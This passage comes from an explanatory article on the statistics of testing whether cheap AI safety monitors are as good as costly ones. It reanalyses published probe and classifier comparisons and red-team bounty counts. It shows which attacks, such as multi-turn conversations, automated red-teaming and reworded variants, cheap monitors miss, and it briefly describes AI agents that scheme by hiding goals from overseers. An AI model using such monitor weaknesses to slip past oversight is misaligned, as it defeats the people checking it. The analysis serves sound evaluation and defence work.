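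Developers often have to guess the discordance rate before the test begins. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) covers trials where researchers review the sample size partway through without learning which treatment is ahead. A developer could similarly count the disagreements in the first few hundred conversations, without checking which monitor was right, and enlarge the test if there are more than expected.

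The simple formula is unreliable for small tests, especially when nearly all the disagreements go one way. This happens when the cheap monitor catches only conversations that the costly one also catches, which is plausible for a probe trained on the costly monitor's verdicts. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, simulated trials of a new treatment that was worse by exactly the margin of 10 points. Simple paired tests should have passed it 5% of the time. With all disagreements in one direction, they passed it up to 18.7% of the time with 30 cases and up to 8.7% with 80. Tango's own test stayed between 3.6% and 5.3% throughout.

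Tango's method also gives a minimum sample size for monitors that never disagree. The developer needs more than (1 − Δ) / Δ × 1.96² cases, where Δ is the margin. This is 189 cases for a margin of 2 points and 381 for a margin of 1 point. In a test with 100 harmful conversations, even perfect agreement does not establish non-inferiority at these margins.

The false-alarm test needs its own sample of harmless conversations. If the monitors disagree on 0.1% of them and the margin is 0.05 percentage points, the formula gives about 31,400 conversations. These are easy to collect, but requiring the cheap monitor to pass both tests also raises the number of harmful cases needed. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* treats diseased and healthy patients as independent groups. If harmful and harmless conversations are treated the same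 way, an 80% chance of passing both tests requires about an 89% chance of passing each, which raises the number of harmful cases from 1,370 to about 1,800.

### Finding enough harmful conversations

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of traffic would need about 13.7 million conversations to include 1,370 harmful ones. Developers can't label that many, so they have to rely largely on attacks that people or models have written for testing.

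Using real traffic requires less labeling if the developer states the margin as a number of extra misses. The developer runs both monitors on all 13.7 million conversations and labels only those that only one monitor flags. If each monitor flags 0.05% of harmless traffic, they disagree on at most about 13,700 harmless conversations. At 7% discordance, they also disagree on about 96 harmful ones, so reviewers label fewer than 14,000 conversations. The number of extra misses in that traffic is the number of harmful conversations that only the costly monitor caught minus the number that only the cheap one caught.

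Labelling only the disagreements does not give either monitor's detection rate, but it does give the number of extra misses, which is enough for a margin based on harm. Running the costly monitor on this much traffic would cost about $3,000 at the GPT-4.1 price given earlier, which is affordable for a single test.

### An audit of compressed language models

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines claims very similar to those about cheap monitors. Compression makes a language model cheaper to run, usually by storing its weights with fewer bits, and people who release compressed models often write that the loss of accuracy is negligible. Singh found 16 eligible claims in research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured in the test itself. None came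 with item-by-item results for the tasks behind the claim, so outsiders cannot calculate the discordance rate or run a paired test. Five came with too little information for Singh to judge whether the test was large enough.

Machine-learning researchers can set a margin in advance. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) did so when comparing how well models solve the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean. The margin was 10 points in either direction, and the differences found ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points. Ten points would be a very wide margin for a monitor.

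Singh also collected item-level results from 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median discordance rate was 12%. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, yet in 128 of these they got different items right. In the most extreme case, on a set of 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34 wrong that the original had got right, and got 34 right that the original had got wrong. About 71% of the comparisons neither established equivalence within 2 points nor detected a difference.

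A benchmark's difficulty was a poor guide to how many items it needed. Models score lower on GPQA than on MMLU, but the discordance rate was 4.8% on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU. A claim based on MMLU therefore needs about three times as many items.

Singh compressed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The GPTQ version solved 74.28% of the problems and the AWQ version solved 73.70%, a difference of 0.58 percentage points. But 9.12% of the problems were solved only by the GPTQ version and 8.54% only by the AWQ version, so the discordance rate was 17.66%. These figures are averages over five runs. Singh calculated that showing equivalence within 2 percentage points would take 2,730 problems.

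The figure of 2,730 problems is too low to show equivalence. Singh's formula uses 1.645 for a 5% error rate and 0.84 for 80% power, which is correct for a non-inferiority test. To show equivalence, a model has to pass two tests. If the true difference is zero, the model can fail because the observed difference is too low or too high, and 80% power allows each failure only 10% of the time. The power term therefore has to be 1.28 instead of 0.84, as in the formula for two one-sided tests in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017). This multiplies the sample size by (1.645 + 1.28)² / (1.645 + 0.84)², or about 1.385, and raises it to about 3,780. With 2,730 problems, the chance of showing equivalence is only 60%.

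The correction changes one result of the audit. Of the 11 claims that Singh could assess, ten came from tests that were large enough for a 2-point margin and still are after the correction. The other claim, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, came from a test with 1,838 items, but Singh's formula required 2,010. The paper did not report a discordance rate, so Singh estimated it from similar comparisons. At the lower quartile of those estimates, the requirement fell to 1,364, and Singh classified the claim as depending on the estimate. The correction raises the lower-quartile requirement to 1,889, so the test was slightly too small even at that estimate. A model can still fail a large enough test, and without the item-level results nobody can check whether any of the 11 models would have passed.

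A developer who only needs to rule out a loss can use the sample size for non-inferiority, which is smaller than the one for equivalence. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) gives an example in which the two treatments have equal event rates, and showing non-inferiority takes 928 patients while showing equivalence takes 1,242, a third more. If the new treatment's event rate is about 5% lower, non-inferiority takes only 668 patients, but equivalence takes 1,469 because the trial must also show that the new treatment is not much better.

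Singh also found that one program for extracting the final answer from a model's text rejected answers written with a dollar sign. Switching to a more flexible program raised the model's measured accuracy on the same output from 23.2% to 56.6%. If a costly monitor writes its verdicts as text, a strict extraction program could make it look worse than it is and help the cheap monitor pass.

### Failures counted in single digits

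Some tests produce only a few failures. Anthropic, for example, has published counts of the vulnerabilities that red-teamers (people hired to attack a system) found in its classifiers. The usual formula of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is unreliable for counts this small. Exact intervals, calculated directly from the probability distribution of the count, avoid this problem but are very wide when failures are rare.

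| Failures observed | 95% interval for the number expected in such a test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper 95% limit. (The table has 3.7 instead of 3 because it leaves out 2.5% at each end.) According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule has been in the medical literature since 1975, and drug-safety staff use it when a side effect does not appear in any trial. For example, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* explains that if none of 1,250 patients given a painkiller had liver problems,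 the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence.

A monitor that catches all 300 harmful conversations in a test could still miss up to 1% of harmful conversations in general, at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 1.5%, or 4.6/n, where n is the number of harmful conversations tested. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a more general formula because researchers may want a confidence level other than 95%.

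The rule covers only failures that the test could have revealed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a study reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Similarly, a red team that finds no way past a monitor in a week may have lacked skill or time.

Comparing two small counts is even harder. Suppose red-teamers spend equal time on two systems, one with the cheap monitor and one with the costly monitor, and find three successful attacks on each. The estimated ratio of the failure rates is 1, but its exact 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 7.5, so the system with the cheap monitor could be seven times as vulnerable. If they find no successful attacks on either system, they learn nothing about the ratio.

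If the system with the cheap monitor failed twice as often as the system with the costly one, each failure would have a two-thirds chance of coming from the cheap monitor's system. Ruling out a doubling therefore takes at least four failures, even if they all come from the costly monitor's system. If the failure rate had doubled, the chance of that result would be (1/3)³ = 3.7% with three failures and (1/3)⁴ = 1.2% with four.

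For larger counts, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of failures. If the true rates and the amount of testing are equal, the number of failures needed per system to rule out a ratio R is

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / ln R)²

| Increase to rule out | Failures needed per system |
|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 33 |
| 1.5 times as many | 96 |
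| 1.25 times as many | 316 |

If red-teamers find one successful attack per 100 hours, ruling out a doubling of that rate takes about 3,300 hours of red-teaming on each system. Better monitors take longer to test.

Drug regulators have used limits of this kind for diabetes drugs, some of which might cause heart attacks. From 2008, the FDA wanted companies to rule out a risk ratio of 1.8 before approval and 1.3 afterwards. According to a 2015 presentation by the software company SAS, this takes a total of 122 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths for the first limit and 611 for the second. (The figures match the formula with 90% power.) The agency later proposed dropping the fixed limits, after companies that followed them had shown that the new drugs carried no excess cardiovascular risk (RAPS, *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*).

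### Variants of the same attack

Developers can easily enlarge a test by rewording each attack many times or translating it into other languages. But the formulas above assume independent cases, and variants of one attack are not independent. If the cheap monitor misses an attack hidden in a poem, it will probably miss other versions of the same poem.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the standard correction. If any two of n results have the same correlation c, they are as informative about the average as

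n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent results. For a comparison of monitors, the relevant correlation is between the scores of +1, 0 and −1. With an invented correlation of 0.3, 50 variants of one attack are worth about 3.2 independent cases, and no number of variants is worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3. The table applies this to different ways of building a test of 1,400 conversations.

| Different attacks | Variants of each | Equivalent independent cases |
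|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 1 | 1,400 |
| 280 | 5 | 636 |
| 140 | 10 | 378 |
| 28 | 50 | 89 |

With 7% discordance, a developer who treated the last test as 1,400 independent cases would report an interval of about ±1.4 points. The correct interval is about ±5.5 points, far too wide for a 2-point margin.

Developers can avoid this mistake by estimating the interval from whole families of attacks. They repeatedly draw families at random, keep all the variants in each, and measure how much the difference between the monitors varies. Gao points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that collecting more rows of data does not fix a wrong choice of unit. Developers should also report the number of families, because the number of conversations is a poor measure of how varied the attacks were.

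### Choosing the best of many candidates

Training a probe takes so little compute that a developer may try dozens, with different layers, training data and ways of combining token scores. If the developer picks the probe that does best on the test data and reports that same result, it will overstate how well the probe works, because the top score is likely to reflect luck as well as quality.

Suppose a developer tests 20 probes on 1,370 harmful conversations, and each probe is truly worse than the costly monitor by exactly the 2-point margin. Each probe then has a 2.5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, and the highest-scoring probe would on average appear 1.3 points better than it is. Similar probes tested on the same conversations give correlated results, which reduces both figures but does not remove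 the bias.

The simplest solution is to choose the probe on one set of conversations and test only that probe on another. The two sets should not share families of attacks, because a probe that happened to do well on the attacks in the first set can have the same advantage in the second. If the developer has only one set, it can divide the test's error rate by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates, the error rate falls from 2.5% to 0.125%, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and the test needs about 2,610 harmful conversations instead of 1,370.

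Different thresholds and training runs count as candidates too. In Singh's GSM8K experiment, the five runs differed only in the random sample of text used to tune the compression. GPTQ was 2.2 points ahead in one run and 2.3 points behind in another, so a researcher who reported only one run could have concluded that either method was better. Similarly, if a developer retrains a probe with a new random seed after testing, the new probe needs its own test because the earlier result applies only to the old one.

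A test set also becomes less useful each time a developer uses it to improve a monitor that failed. After several rounds of retraining and retesting, the developer has in effect used the test data to choose the best of several candidates. Similarly, Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that the statistical guarantee holds for one threshold fixed in advance, and that redeploying repeatedly in response to earlier results requires a stricter error rate or new data.

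## What published comparisons of cheap and costly monitors show

Since 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several academic groups have published comparisons of cheap and costly monitors. The researchers often describe the cheap monitor as "comparable" or "competitive" without saying how much worse it could perform and still fit that description. Where they give the underlying counts, readers can calculate a confidence interval and see which margins the cheap monitor would have met.

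### Losses described as not significant

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large Claude model to detect requests for help with biological weapons, and compared it with separate classifiers of several sizes. They put the cost of the retrained layer at about 4% of the cost of running the large model, an illustrative figure like their estimate for probes. The separate classifier that came closest to it in performance cost about 25% as much as the large model.

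The paper describes this result in four ways. The retrained layer outperforms the separate classifier in the summary, "slightly exceeds" it in the introduction, performs at a similar level in the results section, and "appears to be as powerful" in the conclusion. The first two descriptions are claims of superiority, and the last two are closer to claims of equivalence, which would need a different test.

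The same researchers built cascades in which a probe or the retrained layer screened prompts for their most expensive classifier. They report that this made monitoring more than ten times cheaper "without significantly reducing the performance of the overall system", but they give no margin and no test of the difference. They may mean "significantly" in the statistical sense, in which case they claim only that they detected no difference, or they may mean "importantly", in which case readers would need to know how large a loss they would have considered important.

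For the whole cascade to use less than a tenth of the second-stage classifier's compute, a first-stage probe that uses 0.1% of that compute must pass on less than 9.9% of harmless prompts. The retrained layer uses 4.25%, so it must pass on less than 5.75%.

The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. If these were independent and the monitors disagreed on 7% of them, the 95% interval for the difference in detection rates would be about ±0.6 points, narrow enough for a margin of 1 point. But about 4,000 of the prompts were rewritten versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions. If that set had 100 questions with 40 versions each, and results for versions of the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the 4,000 prompts would provide only as much information as about 315 independent ones. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers who had obtained a harmful answer, and some of these prompts are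 probably variants of each other too.

Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. The published scores are averages over three runs that differed only in the order of the data. With three runs for each of two monitors, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 2.3 times the standard deviation between runs in each direction. If a monitor's score typically varied by 0.01 between runs, the data could not rule out a loss of 0.02 even if the two averages were identical. The researchers also tried retraining the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, but any improvement over retraining a single layer was too small to distinguish from this variation.

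Nobody had tried to get past these monitors, because the red-teamers had attacked a different generation of Claude models and did not know about the probes or the retrained layer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues state this limitation prominently and call for direct attacks on the monitors before deployment. Their results are a good reason to develop the cheap monitors further, but do not establish non-inferiority at any stated margin.

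In a later experiment, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. They used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. With both thresholds set to flag 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and the researchers write that it "almost matches" the classifier. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, despite the equal false-alarm rates on ordinary chats.

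Averaging the scores of the probe and the classifier worked better than either alone. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which makes the combination look somewhat better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well, so the bias is probably small.

### Counts of successful attacks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues then had people attack complete systems. They offered bounties of up to $35,000 for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions, with at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. The table shows their results for four systems, with costs relative to the oldest system.

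| System | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities | Queries by red-teamers | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single costly classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

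The two-stage cascade's rate is almost identical to that of the single costly classifier, and the researchers write that it "matches" it. But both rates come from only seven vulnerabilities.

An exact interval for the ratio of the rates can be calculated from the split of these seven. If both systems were equally vulnerable per query, the cascade would account for 569 / (569 + 226), or 72%, of the vulnerabilities, because it received that share of the queries. It accounted for 5 of 7, or 71%. With only seven cases, however, the 95% interval for its true share, s, runs from 29% to 96%. The ratio of the two rates is

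s / (1 − s) × 226 / 569

which gives an interval from about 0.16 to 10. The cascade could be six times as hard to break as the costly classifier, or ten times as easy. The next table gives the results of the same calculation for other pairs. None of these intervals appears in the paper.

| Comparison | Ratio of vulnerability rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage cascade to single costly classifier | 0.99 | 0.16 to 10 |
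| Final system to single costly classifier | 0.57 | 0.01 to 11 |
| Single costly classifier to older pair | 0.47 | 0.05 to 2.1 |
| Final system to older pair | 0.27 | 0.006 to 1.8 |

The final system had the lowest vulnerability rate of the four, and the researchers describe it as the most robust they tested. The counts do not establish that it is more robust, because every interval in the table includes 1. The three newer systems combined had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. The interval for the ratio of these two rates, 0.15 to 1.1, also includes 1.

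To rule out a doubling of the rate, red-teamers would need to find about 33 vulnerabilities in each system, according to the formula for small counts given earlier. At the costly classifier's rate, that would take about 3.7 million queries per system, more than twice as many as all four systems received together.

These calculations count every query as the same amount of effort, but a query can be a carefully constructed attack or the hundredth small variation on a failed one. The conditions also changed between the campaigns, and the systems protected different Claude models. Before testing the two cheaper systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old questions with the grading criteria, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on every question. It also stopped charging credits for queries, which may have encouraged people to send more of them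 for the same amount of thought.

The researchers counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. The query count therefore depends partly on the monitor the red-teamers were attacking.

Hours of work are a better measure of effort. From server logs, the researchers estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system. The attackers sent about 114 queries an hour, or one every half minute, so many queries were probably minor variations or came from scripts. They found one vulnerability, which gives a 95% interval for the true rate of one in about 69,000 hours to one in about 310. This suggests the system was hard to break, but the researchers don't give total hours for the costly classifier, so we can't tell whether the two were equally hard to break.

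The red-teamers also reported how long individual discoveries took. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. This comparison favours systems with few discoveries, because the fastest of 13 discoveries is likely to be faster than a single discovery. However, the five discoveries in the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average, less than the average for the single costly classifier, where the one attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours.

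Results also depend on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty program found an attack on the two-stage cascade that worked on all eight questions. The researchers disclose in a footnote that experts outside the program found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The results are much clearer on cost and false alarms than on vulnerabilities. In a shadow deployment, where a monitor scores real traffic without acting on it, the final system would have refused 0.050% of queries. This is 12 more refusals per 100,000 queries than with the single costly classifier, or about a third more. A developer could compare this increase with a margin for false alarms, although the two rates come from different periods and different Claude models. For vulnerabilities, the data support only the weaker claim that the final system is hard to break, with an upper limit of about 28 high-risk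 vulnerabilities per million queries.

### Nine error rates in one score

Kramár and colleagues used far more data to compare probes with prompted Gemini models. They tested how well the monitors detected requests for help with cyberattacks, using four sets of harmless requests and five sets of attacks. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

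| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Misses** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
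| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The probe did as well as Flash or better on five of the nine sets, but it missed about twice as many of both the multi-turn attacks and the attacks from automated red-teaming. These differences hardly affect the total because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests at 50, false alarms on harmless security questions at 2, and misses at 5. Their reason, that almost all real traffic is harmless, is sensible.

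The published totals, however, match a weight of 2 for misses, not the stated 5. With the stated weights, the totals would be about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash, and the gap between them would grow from 0.6 to 1.1 points.

With the weights that reproduce the published totals, the two sets of ordinary requests make up 88% of the score, and each set of attacks makes up less than 2%. On 812 very long ordinary requests, the probe raised 10 false alarms and Flash raised 6, and the four extra false alarms add about 0.22 points to the probe's total. The probe also missed 33 more multi-turn attacks than Flash did, which adds about the same amount.

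The weights can even reverse the ranking. The researchers originally gave misses less weight, and they report those results in an appendix. With its threshold reset for those weights, the same type of probe had a total error of 0.88%, a third lower than Flash's 1.32%, but it missed 70% of the attacks from automated red-teaming and 39% of the multi-turn attacks. The researchers dropped this weighting because it led to such high miss rates.

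The confidence intervals for the two totals overlap, but they are hard to compare because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. For each type of probe, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. The probe's interval estimates how much the result would change if they repeated this process. Flash needed no training, so its interval estimates the effect of using a different sample of test cases. A non-inferiority test needs one interval for the difference between the monitors, and that interval must include both kinds of uncertainty.

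Readers can calculate part of this interval for a single set of attacks. The percentages for multi-turn attacks correspond to 68 misses by the probe and 35 by Flash among 259 conversations. (The paper lists 320 conversations in this set, but no whole number of misses out of 320 gives Flash's rate of 13.51%.) The researchers do not report how often both monitors missed the same conversation. If the monitors never did, the interval is at its widest, and the probe's miss rate is 5 to 20 percentage points higher than Flash's. For automated red-teaming, where the probe missed 183 of 431 attacks and Flash missed 89, the same calculation gives 15 to 29 points.

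These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the sample of test cases, but they support the conclusion that this probe is inferior to Flash on both kinds of attack at any margin up to 5 points. That is a stronger finding than a failure to show non-inferiority. The probe did better on known jailbreaks, but that set of about 17,000 prompts is much less informative than its size suggests, because the researchers made it by applying a list of published jailbreaks to the same harmful requests.

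A cascade of the two monitors did better than either alone. At the cascade's best setting, the probe sent about 8% of requests to Flash. The researchers report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, but they warn that most of the settings they tried have overlapping intervals. They found the best setting by comparing results on the test data, so a developer would need to fix the two thresholds and test that cascade again on new data. The developer would also need to check multi-turn attacks separately, because a low total error does not show that Flash caught what the probe missed.

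### Which costly monitor is the reference

A cheap monitor can look good or bad depending on which monitor it is compared with. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake by the AI could do serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. They compared the probes with prompted and fine-tuned language models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

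"Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes" reports that probes are "comparable" to medium-sized language-model monitors (8 to 12 billion parameters) and use about a millionth of the compute. That comparison is based on AUROC, which averaged above 0.91 across six data sets. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model detected 55%.

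The six test sets contain about 6,460 conversations, half of them high-stakes. Pooling all six and recalculating gives a loss of roughly 9 to 15 points, even if the two monitors disagreed as often as their detection rates allow. This range leaves out the uncertainty in setting the thresholds, but it is strong evidence that the probe is worse than the best language model by more than any margin a developer is likely to accept. The researchers similarly conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms affect users directly. They recommend probes as a first stage that can tolerate false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%.

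The study could have made the monitors look more alike than they would in use. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers discarded those it considered ambiguous or was unsure about. Monitors probably differ more often on such cases. The error bars cover only differences between training runs, so the prompted language models, which needed no training, have none.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the probes on a small number of conversations from the same sources as the test data. With enough of these, the probes had a higher average AUROC than the best prompted model. The researchers acknowledge that the fine-tuned language models did not get the same extra data. The result therefore shows that a probe improves with examples from the setting where it will be used, but not that it is as good as a language model adapted with equal care.

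A cheap monitor can also be compared with another cheap monitor. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) added terms to a standard probe. The standard probe is the first term, the second adds products of two activations, the third adds products of three, and so on. The monitor computes the first term and stops if the probability of harm is clearly high or clearly low. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again.

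Oldfield and colleagues report that this stepwise version performs "on par" with computing every term for every prompt. The reference was the full version of the same probe, so the comparison is useful for engineers who have already decided to use such a probe, but it provides no evidence about replacing a language model. The test set had about 1,700 harmful and harmless prompts. Assuming half were harmful, it would be large enough for a margin of 2 points only if the two versions disagreed on less than about 4% of the harmful prompts.

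Other researchers do not claim that their monitors match the strongest ones. In 2026, one group trained small open models to detect scheming, in which an AI agent pursues a goal it was not given and hides this from the people overseeing it. The monitors saw only the agent's actions, not its reasoning. On six data sets unlike the training data, the group's best monitor, built from Qwen3.5-27B, outperformed Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and other inexpensive prompted models, as well as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It performed worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which cost more to run.

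The group describes several of its monitors as lying on the cost-performance frontier, meaning no other monitor in the comparison was both cheaper and better. This claim is useful, but a cheaper monitor on the frontier can still perform much worse than a costlier one. A monitor that catches 40% of scheming at almost no cost could be on the same frontier as one that catches 90% at a high price. The group also measured performance over false-alarm rates from 0 to 20%, which extends far beyond what most services could tolerate. A developer switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to the trained monitor would still have to set a margin for acceptable loss and compare the two at the intended threshold.

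### A large loss on one data set

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, by Mona Schirmer and colleagues, compares two rules for deciding when to stop a model partway through an answer or conversation. Both rules use the same scores from a separate model, the verifier, which rates how safe the text is after each step. The more complicated rule, E-valuator, trains a small classifier for each step and estimates how much more likely the whole history of scores would be in an unsafe conversation than in a safe one. The simple rule raises an alarm as soon as one score falls below a fixed threshold.

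To set this threshold, the researchers use n conversations known to be safe. If a threshold causes k false alarms among them, they estimate its false-alarm rate as (k + 1) / (n + 1), as if there had been one more conversation and one more false alarm. They then choose the threshold that catches the most while keeping this estimate within the limit. For a limit of 5%, they need at least 19 safe conversations, because 1/20 is 5%. The guarantee is weaker than the one that required 59 harmless cases in Gao's experiment, because it holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data. (They also test a stricter version that holds with high probability.)

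Schirmer and colleagues call the simple rule "competitive" with E-valuator. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article about the study, gives the detection rates. The first three rows are for a false-alarm limit of 20%.

| What the monitor had to detect | Simple threshold | E-valuator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions to maths problems by Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong solutions to maths problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% |
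| Harmful answers in the FineHarm data set | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmful conversations with human red-teamers | 32% | 54% |

The simple rule loses less than 6 points on average, but nearly all of that comes from the last row, where it loses 22 points. This is the only data set in which people tried over several turns to get harmful answers, so it is the most relevant of the four for a developer worried about misuse. A margin applied to the average could allow this loss, but a margin applied to each data set would not.

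The simple rule did raise its alarms earlier in the red-teaming conversations, after 26% of the conversation on average compared with 55% for E-valuator. An earlier alarm means the user sees less harmful text. However, each average covers only the conversations that the method caught. The harm may have appeared late in the conversations that only E-valuator caught, which would raise E-valuator's average even if it was as quick as the simple rule on the rest.

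Replacing E-valuator with a threshold saves little money, because both rules need the verifier, which does most of the computing. Removing the verifier is therefore a better test of a cheap monitor. The researchers tried this too, using instead the probabilities that Mistral 7B had assigned to its own words, which are free because the model computes them anyway. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the share of wrong maths solutions detected fell from over 90% to about 50%, which they report as too large a loss to ignore.

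### Requests that the model refuses anyway

A monitor's detection rate on a test set of harmful requests can overstate how much protection it adds. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that the monitored model and its monitors both tend to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm, so they tend to stop the same requests. Many of a monitor's detections therefore add no protection, because the model would have refused those requests anyway. The researchers recommend separately reporting how many harmful requests a monitor catches among those the model would have answered.

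This could change the result of a non-inferiority test. In an invented example, a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100.

| | Costly monitor | Cheap monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among 900 requests that the model refuses | 855 | 865 |
| Caught among 100 requests that the model answers | 45 | 25 |
| Caught in total | 900 | 890 |

Without a monitor, 100 harmful answers would reach users. The costly monitor stops 45 of them and the cheap one stops 25, so switching to the cheap monitor raises the number that get through from 55 to 75. Yet the cheap monitor's overall detection rate is only 1 point lower, so with enough data it would pass a test that allows a 2-point drop.

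The bounty programs at Anthropic avoid this problem because they count only attacks that produce a harmful answer. The red-teamers' 2,500 prompts in the earlier Anthropic study also avoid it, at least for the model they attacked. The Gemini comparison measures whether a monitor flags a request, and most of its attack sets include requests regardless of whether Gemini would have answered them. The automated red-teaming set is closer to the cases that matter because the researchers checked that the model's responses were harmful. The probe had its highest miss rate on that set.

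### Margins, intervals and verdicts

None of the studies in the table below declared a margin in advance. Sometimes this makes little difference to the verdict. If the interval starts at a loss of 5 points, the study can't show that the cheaper monitor is as good under any margin up to 5 points. If the interval includes a tenfold increase in vulnerabilities, the study can't show it under any margin that a developer could defend. All the intervals were recalculated from published figures.

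| Study and comparison | Declared margin | 95% interval for the cheap monitor | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues: one retrained layer against a classifier costing about 25% | None | None published | Cannot be judged |
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues: cascade against the most expensive classifier | None | None published | Cannot be judged |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues: two-stage cascade against the single costly classifier | None | 0.16 to 10 times the vulnerability rate | Not shown |
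| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues: final system against the single costly classifier | None | 0.01 to 11 times the vulnerability rate | Not shown |
| Kramár and colleagues: probe against Gemini 2.5 Flash, multi-turn attacks | None | 5 to 20 points more misses | No, at margins up to 5 points |
| Kramár and colleagues: probe against Gemini 2.5 Flash, automated red-teaming | None | 15 to 29 points more misses | No, at margins up to 15 points |
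| McKenzie and colleagues: probe against the best language model, 1% false alarms | None | About 9 to 15 points fewer detections | No, at margins up to about 9 points |
| Schirmer and colleagues: simple threshold against E-valuator, red-teaming conversations | None | None published; observed loss of 22 points | Not shown |

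## When a good test result does not carry over to deployment

A cheap monitor can perform within a sensible margin of the costly one in a large test and still do much worse than it in deployment. Sometimes the test could not have detected the difference. In other cases, conditions change after the test, or attackers learn what the cheap monitor misses.

### Tests that make monitors look alike

Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to detect a difference between two treatments if there is one. The European Medicines Agency considers it critical for non-inferiority trials. Careless work makes two drugs look more alike than they are, which can make a better drug fail a superiority trial but helps a worse drug pass a non-inferiority trial.

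A non-inferiority test protects against small samples, because they make the confidence interval too wide for the cheaper monitor to pass. But if the study makes the difference between the two monitors smaller than it would be in deployment, the test won't catch the error, and more data will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

Easy test cases can make a cheap monitor look nearly as good as a costly one. Suppose the costly monitor catches 80% of subtle attacks and the cheap one 60%, while both catch 99% of blatant ones. If half the attacks in the test are subtle, the cheap monitor's overall catch rate is 10 percentage points lower. If only one in 20 is subtle, the gap is 1 point, and the cheap monitor could meet a 2-point margin.

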